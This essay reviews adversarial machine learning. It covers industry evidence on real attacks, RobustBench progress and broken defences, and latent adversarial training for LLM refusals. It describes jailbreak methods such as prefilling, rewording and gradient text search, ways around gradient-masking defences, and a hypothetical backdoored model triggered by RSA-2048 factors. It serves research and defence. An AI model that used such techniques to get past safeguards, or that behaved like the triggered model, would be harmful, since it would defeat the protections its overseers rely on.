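The other two case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues examine the defenses an attacker must get past and the resources an attack requires. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many inputs. Deep learning helps most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and delays its response, so a spammer whose account stops working may not know which message caused it or whether a model was involved. In the standard problem, by contrast, the attacker has the model's parameters and gets immediate answers.

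The third case was the 2021 anti-phishing contest of MLSEC, which Gao, Samtani and Ampel describe as an annual competition on evading machine-learning detectors in real-world settings. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, in as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last, so a criminal who wants pages online quickly might well prefer the third-placed team's attack, even though it took more queries.

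Contestants have different incentives from criminals, but they had a strong reason to use few queries, so it is informative that expertise was enough to win.

 

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They classed 88 (about 6%) as adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 (89%) considered only deep learning, although deployed systems often combine it with simpler methods. Only three papers gave a cost in money, none counted human effort, and half released their code. The researchers stress that the individual findings still matter but object to the overall pattern. They want threat models to describe the whole system and include the attacker's costs. They quote a comment that the main expense is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature, not the optimisation.

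### What outsiders can reach

The experiences of three companies can't show how common the conditions for academic attacks are. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, 201 of whom answered every question. The researchers asked respondents what a third party could see or change, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack.

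A white-box evasion attack requires access to the model and the ability to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of participants reported both, while 34.6% reported the ability to submit inputs, with or without access to the model. These figures measure the opportunity to attack and don't show how many of those models anyone has attacked.

Many black-box attacks also need repeated queries. The survey compared the number of queries that participants allowed with the number that 11 published attacks needed.

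| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on a range that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher, so the last three rows can be added together, giving about 24% of participants. However, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks with claimed success rates above 95% did worse against real cloud services, because common mistakes in earlier tests had exaggerated their efficiency.

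An attacker who can't send many queries can still rely on transfer from a substitute model. In the survey, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned third-party models, which may make a good substitute easier to find. Grosse and colleagues therefore ask for more research on transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor its data. They recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, and about three-quarters of the participants' companies had headquarters in Europe or North America, so the survey's percentages may not hold for industry as a whole.

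### Why companies rarely defend their models

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers and found several obstacles to defending models against adversarial attacks. Employers gave practitioners little reason to learn about the attacks, and most of the available material consisted of research papers. Practitioners also couldn't assess the risk. Almost none had tested or considered testing a model against an attacker before release, and none reported monitoring a model for such attacks. Companies had not made clear who was responsible for defending models, machine-learning and security teams rarely talked to each other, and other goals took priority. The practitioners' lack of defences is therefore weaker evidence for the critics than it would be if they had studied the threat and dismissed it.

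Practitioners who don't monitor for attacks can't report them, which weakens any inference from their silence. But many of the study's 21 interviewees forecast sales, prices or public finances, and it isn't obvious who would want to perturb those inputs. Some of them may have been right to spend their time elsewhere, even if they had never considered the question. The sample is large enough to identify obstacles but too small to measure how common they are.

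Hyrum Anderson, one of Apruzzese's co-authors, had described a similar gap from inside Microsoft in his 2021 talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*. He cited a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. His team had tested Microsoft's systems by attacking them, and concluded that ordinary access controls and permissions were still the most important protection.

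### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper, argue that most companies are right not to use robust models. Their argument starts from a simple comparison of costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary mistake costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume, in the robust model's favour, that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input. The robust model is then worth using if

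$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

A defense is worth adopting if the saving from attacks that now fail exceeds the cost of extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the condition becomes pA > z, where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the current accuracy, and z is the accuracy lost. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a company should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

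The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points of accuracy, falling from 95.2% to 87.3%. By this formula, attacks would have to make up at least 8.3% of inputs. The real threshold is higher, about 15%, because the robust network got only 45.8% of images right under a twenty-step attack. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.17%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does. These thresholds also leave out the extra computation for training, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount.

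Security practitioners consider white-box evasion impractical against most companies, since an attacker with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. Someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the medical record. Practitioners consider black-box evasion realistic, but companies can often make it harder without changing the model's design. They can require a credit card to open an account, retrain every few months so that old attacks stop working, or have people check a random sample of predictions.

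Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, which face other states with enormous resources, for banks, where a successful attack pays well, and for companies whose models other businesses build into their products. Robustness also matters more if a model has leaked or runs on customers' own machines, where an attacker can reverse-engineer it. For example, researchers studying Cylance's antivirus software found that adding certain strings to malicious files made them look harmless to it. Raff and colleagues accept that robust methods were one of the few workable remedies there. However, that attack added content to a file, so a small limit on pixel changes wouldn't describe it.

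### What the incident records contain

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It held 42 case studies in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. These include both incidents and exercises, so the total isn't a count of crimes. In the case reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team (people who attack a system to test it) optimised inputs with full knowledge of the model. MITRE's own red team carried out the attack in PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*. The phishing-page case is classed as an incident, and the attackers in it changed logos by hand.

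Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, after removing those that relied only on human effort. Several were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the affected company. The clearest crime was a $77 million fraud against a Chinese government tax system. The criminals passed its machine-learning face checks with stolen photographs and deepfakes (synthetic images or videos of real people), which imitated a face instead of slightly perturbing one.

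Vectra AI notes that ATLAS added techniques for attacking a different kind of system, AI agents, in February 2026. MITRE (2026) describes a new filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, monthly updates, and a first rapid report on emerging incidents. These changes should make it easier to tell a demonstrated attack from one that criminals use, but they haven't yet produced a confirmed case of criminals using norm-bounded evasion. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that a real intruder had used gradients. It doesn't report a new search for such evidence.

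### How much the missing cases prove

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic research on adversarial examples. Mink and colleagues likewise think that reports may understate the number of attacks, because attacks are hard to detect and few organisations audit their models. A bank would eventually notice missing money, but it might record the loss as ordinary fraud and never examine the image that got past its classifier.

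*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could work much as a gradient attack does without computing the gradient, by trying random changes, keeping the best and repeating. The resulting perturbation could still be small, so evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is weaker than evidence about the size of their changes. The phishing studies are valuable because they examined the altered pages themselves.

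Raff and colleagues expect attackers to switch to adversarial attacks eventually, if companies improve their ordinary security and their models until no easier attack is left. This is plausible, and it would justify some research before the first incident. If they are right, subtle attacks should appear first against well-defended targets with a lot to lose, such as banks. Phishers, at least, were still getting past modern detectors with tricks that, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, have been known for decades. Attackers who use perturbed images against AI agents could have a new reason to hide their changes.

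Random audits would provide better evidence than waiting for reports. A company could inspect a random sample of all its classifier's decisions, including the confident ones that the phishing study missed. If attacks made up 0.1% of inputs, the chance of finding none among 3,000 would be

$$(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.05$$

If inspectors checked 3,000 submissions and found no attacks, that would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, provided they could recognise an attack. They would need to look for an unaltered original, or for a series of nearly identical submissions from someone searching for a perturbation that works, because a wrong label could also be an ordinary classifier mistake.

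Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes phishing kits that automatically make visible changes to a page's layout, background, logo and colours. If investigators found a kit that computed small perturbations instead, that would show someone had paid to develop it and expected other criminals to use it.

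## What a decade of work on the standard problem achieved

Researchers who studied small perturbations wanted to build classifiers that withstand them, and we can measure their progress whether or not criminals ever use such perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% for the network that Mądry and colleagues described in 2017 to 74% in 2024. That record still stood on the main public ranking in the spring of 2026. Over the same years, researchers also published dozens of defences that turned out not to work.

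### How AutoAttack and RobustBench work

Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and for years each research group chose its own. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of the iterated gradient attack that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One of these increases the ordinary training loss, and the other increases a loss based on the gaps between the model's class scores, which still gives a usable gradient when the model is so confident that the ordinary loss is almost flat. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake.

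An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under all four:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in\{1,2,3,4\}}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^{a})=y_i\big]$$

The attacks run in order, each only on the images that the model still labels correctly after the previous ones. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show this in *RobustBench*, the documentation for a public ranking of defences, using 50 images and only the two gradient attacks. The model labelled 46 images correctly before the attacks. The first attack made it mislabel 19 of them, and the second made it mislabel one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%. A simpler gradient attack on the same model and images had left 58% correct.

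RobustBench runs all four attacks on every model it ranks. But a fixed set of attacks can't be tailored to every defence, so the organisers restrict which models they accept. A model's gradients must generally be non-zero, which rules out a defence that rounds pixel values before classifying the image. The model must give the same output for the same input every time, so it can't add random noise. It also can't run an optimisation procedure when given an image, as some defences do to clean up the image before classifying it. Croce and colleagues explain that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, though they acknowledge that this isn't true of defences with proven robustness, such as randomised smoothing.

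The ranking therefore mostly covers ordinary networks with adversarial training, and a defence's absence isn't evidence that it fails. AutoAttack can also be too weak for a model the organisers accepted. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the true worst case. The organisers partly address this by inviting attacks designed for a particular model and listing the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

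These extra attacks have changed the top of the table. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced its score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the uncorrected figure to name MeanSparse the most robust model. Similarly, a 2021 defence based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when attackers reused perturbations computed on the network it was built from, which scores 66.56% on its own.

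### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table shows the successive records on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with an iterated attack | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
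| 2020 | Extra photographs and a much larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better ways of varying the training images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a better balance of network size and data | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under their twenty-step attack. Years of better attacks have lowered it by less than two percentage points, a good record in a field where many reported figures later fell to almost zero.

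Better training methods account for nearly half of the rise. The 2017 entry uses a network called WideResNet-34-10. The best entry with the same network and no extra or synthetic images reaches 58.04%, so changes to the loss and the training procedure added about 14 points. Most of the other 16 points came from more images, larger networks and the computation to train them.

The effect of the images is clearest in a single design, WideResNet-28-10, which reached 60.73% with one million synthetic images and 63.38% with 100 million, both in 2021. In 2023 it reached 67.31% with only 20 million images from a better generator. The training procedures also differed, but the comparison suggests that the quality of the images matters as well as their number. RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images as extra data, so a model trained on hundreds of millions of them can still be listed as using no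 extra data.

Larger networks helped mainly when there were enough images to train them. In one 2020 paper, moving to a network with 267 million parameters raised robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87% when the training data included extra photographs. Without the extra photographs, moving to that network from another fairly large one raised robust accuracy only from 56.82% to 57.14%.

All of this takes a lot of computation because adversarial training requires attacking every image before the model learns from it. With the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to the paper that set the record, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

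### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more of the same would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. Leaving out the terms for image quality, it is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

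N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same.

The formula implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the computation used to train it, and that a smaller network trained on more images would do better. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. They then used more computation and reached 73.71%.

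The long-range prediction was much less encouraging. Even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time, by the paper's estimate. The paper's record model had used a little over 10²¹, so this is an extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude from a single family of networks. I wouldn't trust the exact number, but it is good evidence that scaling up the 2024 methods was not a practical route to a solution.

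Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test itself caused the predicted ceiling on accuracy, so three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had got wrong. On average, the three people were right on about 64% of them. Assuming they would also have been right on every image the model got right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

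They classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the attack had probably destroyed or replaced the labelled object. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters identified the object correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the raters made the same mistake, for instance because the attack had drawn a recognisable animal of another class.

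This matters for the relevance critique because a perturbation of 8/255 had seemed too small to change the correct label of a CIFAR-10 image. It apparently does change the label for about 7% of the test images, at least when the attack targets a highly robust network. Attacks on such networks tend to produce changes that people can see too. Without these invalid images, the record model scores 79.49% and the estimated human average is 96.46%. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from a flaw in the test, but most of it remains after the correction.

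The human study was small, and its raters knew what the project was about. They also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images, though their accuracy there was about 25% higher. The attacks that produced the images targeted the network rather than the raters. An attacker who could target people might push human accuracy below 90%.

### After 2024

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper on a related defence, still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' model as first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel's comparison, published the following month, covers all 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 list, none of them from after 2024.

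Researchers were still trying to improve on these methods. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) introduced a method in which the classifier learns from an image generator's internal representations of images as well as from the generated images. Adding the representations raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

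Much of the work doesn't aim for the highest robust accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares components that researchers can add to an existing network. With one of these components, also from 2026, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 48.10% under AutoAttack, ten points below what better training had already achieved with the same network. A low score isn't a problem if the aim is to learn what a component adds, but it does mean that papers can keep appearing without the best result steadily improving.

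RobustBench can also understate progress, because researchers have to submit their models to be listed. On ImageNet, for example, its table of downloadable models shows robust accuracy rising from 29.22% in 2019 to 59.68% for the best entry, at the usual budget of 4/255 (half the CIFAR-10 budget). The table omits a model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) that was trained on about a billion web images and beat the previous l-infinity record by 11.4 points. If that record was the 59.56% in RobustBench's table, the new one is about 71%.

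Progress has been slower on CIFAR-100, where the best entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. It uses a network and 50 million synthetic images of the same kind as the entry that reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With a hundred classes, an attacker has many more wrong labels to aim for.

### What certificates add

All these scores are upper bounds. A certificate gives a lower bound, so together they bracket the truth:

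$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes a 2020 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack, so we know its true robust accuracy to within half a point. The tradeoff is that it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The 2024 record holder labels 93.68% of them correctly, but we know only that its true robust accuracy is at most 73.71%.

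RobustBench focuses on defences without certificates, so its list isn't a good guide to the best certified results, but the trade-off is typical. Schwinn and colleagues note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most certification methods either didn't scale to large datasets or needed much more computation. A large gap also usually remains between what can be proved and what attacks can achieve. Randomised smoothing works on ImageNet, but the 49% accuracy that Cohen and colleagues certified holds only for a very small l2 budget.

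### The cost on ordinary images

Papers on defences usually give a model's clean accuracy but not what an undefended model would have scored. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 defended models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below the 99.5% of the best undefended classifier. Part of that gap arises because the defended models use older network designs. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points.

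| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against a similar network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons with a similar network are approximate, because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact design. The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, so the accuracy gap has narrowed as robustness has risen.

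Lower accuracy on ordinary images is still a substantial disadvantage for anyone who faces the test-set attack. An attacker needs about 16 tries on average to find an ordinary image that the 2024 record holder, the most robust model in the table, gets wrong, compared with about 200 for the best undefended classifier.

### Why so many evaluations were wrong

Four defences from 2019 and 2020 near the bottom of RobustBench's list have more than 89% clean accuracy but less than 1.5% robust accuracy, and one has exactly 0%. Major conferences accepted two of the four. *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work has shown to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence is no longer considered a research contribution, so attackers report several breaks in one paper. Anish Athalye and colleagues did this in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in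 2020, although the defences' developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

The most common mistake was to confuse a model that is hard to attack using gradients with one that is hard to fool. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to one decimal place. Values of 0.43 and 0.431 both become 0.4, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack leaves the pixel unchanged. But a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise the value from 0.43 to 0.461, which rounds to 0.5. The adversarial example exists, but the gradient attack can't find it.

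An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by computing the gradient as if the defence left the value unchanged, which is nearly true, and then testing the result on the real model. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, because the gradient from a single run is unreliable. According to Schwinn and colleagues, a few principles like these were enough to break most defences, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out.

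Defences kept failing even though researchers knew this. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence accepted at a top computer-security conference. Its evaluation code included a substitute gradient of the kind just described, in a place where it weakened the attack. Carlini removed it by changing one line, and the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The researchers replied that their code had been incomplete and added a rounding step that the paper hadn't mentioned. The new version lacked a substitute gradient where the attack needed one. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defence a second time. Two months later the researchers sent a third version, which he broke by disabling one line.

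A reader could have spotted the problem without running any code. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST digits when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square, since

$$|x_i-0.5|\le 0.5\quad\text{for every pixel value } x_i\in[0,1]$$

A classifier has to give all the grey squares the same label, so with ten classes it can't be right much more than 10% of the time. The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack, although an attacker could have kept accuracy at 83% by leaving the images unchanged. A defence accepted at the same conference a year earlier had claimed to hold up against changes of 2.5 on that 0-to-1 scale.

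Checking a defence by experiment can be hard. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues, selected 211 papers that described defences and had public code. The code ran for only 46 of them. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, and don't show that the results were wrong. The paper then tested whether language models could break the working defences. In early 2025, the best automated attacker broke 21% of them. Another broke 75% of a set of simplified defences written for teaching but only 13% of the real ones, which suggests that untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty.

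Nearly all the successful entries use adversarial training, a family of methods whose scores have held up through years of attempts to lower them. Few of researchers' many other ideas added anything that lasted.

### Fog, noise and other changes

Critics of the standard problem doubted that its solutions would help with anything else. RobustBench also tests some models on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the test images with noise, blur, fog and other common damage. No attacker chooses the damage, so this test is easier than the ones Gilmer and colleagues had in mind, but it shows whether training against small perturbations also helps with changes far outside the budget.

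| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| Trained against l-infinity perturbations, no extra images | 88.71% | 80.12% |
| Trained against l-infinity perturbations, larger, with extra photographs | 92.23% | 82.82% |
| Trained against l2 perturbations, larger, with extra photographs | 95.74% | 88.23% |
| Trained on varied mixtures of image edits (AugMix) | 95.08% | 88.82% |

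Without extra images, norm-bounded training raises average accuracy on damaged pictures by nearly seven points but lowers accuracy on clean ones by six. AugMix, which never computes an attack, does better on both with a much smaller network. The best model in the full list uses compressed networks and no adversarial training, and its accuracy on damaged pictures is 92.78%.

A large failure on foggy images is not visible in the average. In the heaviest fog, the ordinary network is right 74.4% of the time, while three networks trained against l-infinity perturbations are right 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% of the time. Gilmer and Hendrycks had pointed to the same weakness in 2019. It probably arises because such training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad areas of light and dark. That helps with noise and blur, which mostly damage the detail, but fog changes the broad areas.

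On ImageNet, there is no sign that training against l-infinity perturbations improves overall accuracy on damaged images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 39.48% of them correctly, compared with 36.09% for a wider network trained this way. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix reaches 49.33%.

Protection against an attacker who picks a different kind of change is harder to establish. Croce and colleagues list robustness to unseen perturbations among their reasons for studying lp norms, citing 2019 work by Daniel Kang and others. But the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had fallen to 0% accuracy when the attacker could redraw the background. Scionis and colleagues point out that even within the lp family, a network trained against faint changes to every pixel may be much weaker against large changes to a few. RobustBench doesn't test for this. The training seems to help against changes that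 resemble small perturbations, such as noise, but it may make a model worse on those that don't.

### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented this history as a cautionary tale to researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. These researchers' models refuse plain requests for harmful things but comply when someone finds the right wording. Carlini thought this closely resembled the problem his own field had failed to solve.

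Carlini began by describing how favourable the conditions had been. Everyone agreed what a correct answer was, and an attacker could search for mistakes with the same gradient method that trains the network, whereas people have to hunt for bugs in conventional software one at a time. Researchers still kept getting the evaluation wrong. He showed a recording of himself breaking a defence from a 2024 security conference. The classifier had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the researchers' own attack appeared to raise it to 100% on a sample. Carlini changed one character to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

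To be fair to the field, he then turned to its best work. When AutoAttack came out in 2020, progress on CIFAR-10 looked roughly linear, and that trend would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, he said, "We plateaued." He said researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress on this one small problem". He acknowledged that the problem might have been too hard, since the attacker knows everything about the model and can change any pixel.

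The RobustBench figures support a milder version of this. The record rose by nearly eight points a year from 2017 to 2019 and by about three a year from then until 2024. Progress slowed a lot after 2019 but continued until 2024, and "plateau" is a fair description of the list since then. The figure of nine thousand papers probably comes from Carlini's own list, which covers many other subjects, so it is likely too high for this one small problem. Carlini also said that any five-year-old could solve the problem, but the adults who labelled Bartoldson and colleagues' images found some of them impossible.

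Carlini expected alignment researchers to have a harder time. Nobody can write a mathematical function that determines whether a reply explains how to build a bomb, so there is nothing exact to optimise or test. Text comes in discrete words, which makes gradient attacks less effective. He feared the same cycle of claims would repeat, this time with no automatic way to check them. He thought anyone who picks a strictly harder problem than adversarial examples is "going to lose", so he advised choosing problems that can be solved without solving adversarial examples first.

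In the discussion afterwards, Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, because an attacker has far fewer possible inputs. But he said he could find out within two days whether a defence for images worked, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

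## What the work contributed to other problems

Work on a proxy problem can be useful even if nobody solves it, provided that its methods work on other problems. Defenders of the standard problem expect such benefits, and several later lines of research do use its tools. But a benefit counts in favour of the papers that followed the 2018 critique only if it depends on something those papers found. Later researchers could have used the gradient attacks of 2014 and the adversarial training of 2017 even if everyone had stopped working on the standard problem in July 2018.

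### Perturbing a language model's activations

Gradient attacks on images led to methods that use gradients to search for text that makes a language model fail, such as GCG.

These searches are slow, partly because text comes in discrete words, which can't be changed by small amounts. Latent adversarial training avoids the search by perturbing the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of the text. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hope that a model trained to withstand these perturbations will also behave well on inputs that its developers never thought to test. They explain that they aren't trying to stop an attacker who can edit activations.

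Let f be the layers up to the chosen one, which turn an input x into activations, and let g be the remaining layers, which turn the activations into an output. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the objective that Mądry and colleagues used for images, except that they added δ to the input.

In Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the perturbation pushes the model towards a particular bad answer. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. One round goes roughly like this:

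1. The model reads the request and computes its activations. The trainer will perturb them at four layers spread through the network.
2. The trainer computes which small change to the activations would make the harmful answer more likely, and takes a step in that direction.
3. If the change now exceeds the limit, the trainer shrinks it. With an l2 limit of 2.0, a change of length 2.5 gets multiplied by 0.8.
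4. After several steps, the trainer freezes the change and adjusts the model's parameters to make the refusal more likely despite it.
5. The trainer also includes ordinary conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses the limit of 2.0 and applies eight attack steps at four layers. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses the method to make models answer consistently when people reword a question, rather than to defend against an attacker.

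Sheshadri and colleagues tested their version on Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
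| Gradient-based search for text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement in the last two rows. The final column also includes perturbations of the word embeddings, the numbers that represent the input text, so the rest of the improvement can't all be attributed to perturbing the deeper layers. The score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the researchers could still get past the model's refusals with prompts they wrote by hand. The method's biggest advantage is that it takes less computation. On an older model, it roughly matched or beat training on text found by gradient search on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

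The later methods clearly draw on image research, mostly on early papers. Casper and colleagues take their objective and attack from the 2017 work of Mądry and colleagues. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the method as an adaptation of the adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. By 2018, researchers had already perturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers to improve robustness to norm-bounded adversarial examples.

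The idea also has a separate origin in alignment theory. Evan Hubinger's essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. Testers can't write that input, so they can't find the bad behaviour by searching for inputs. Adam Jermyn's essay *Latent Adversarial Training* proposed letting an adversary trigger the behaviour directly by changing the model's internal activations. Neither essay builds on results about image perturbations. Somebody would probably have tried this without the image literature, but they would have needed an algorithm, which that literature already had.

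### Whether realistic activations lie inside the ball

Limiting the size of the change raises much the same doubt here as it did for images. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a funder's call for research proposals on AI safety, points out that current methods search only within a small distance of activations the model has already produced. Some inputs may produce activations much further away, perhaps especially those that cause rare and serious misbehaviour. A reader of Jermyn's essay gave a hypothetical example in which the RSA-2048 model has one activation that stays near zero until the factors appear and then becomes very large. An adversary limited to small changes couldn't switch it on directly.

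The ball can also contain activations that no text would produce, and the trainer may then sacrifice performance to handle situations that can't arise. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such activations exist, but they think being able to use them is why the method might catch failures that a search over inputs would miss.

Open Philanthropy has proposed replacing the ball with an ellipsoid that fits the way real activations vary. If activations typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, a ball of radius 2 allows a fifth of the normal variation in the first direction and 20 times the normal variation in the second. An ellipsoid would allow the same multiple in both. It isn't clear how much this would help. Casper and colleagues adjusted the distance for differences between individual neurons and saw no clear benefit, but that correction is cruder than an ellipsoid.

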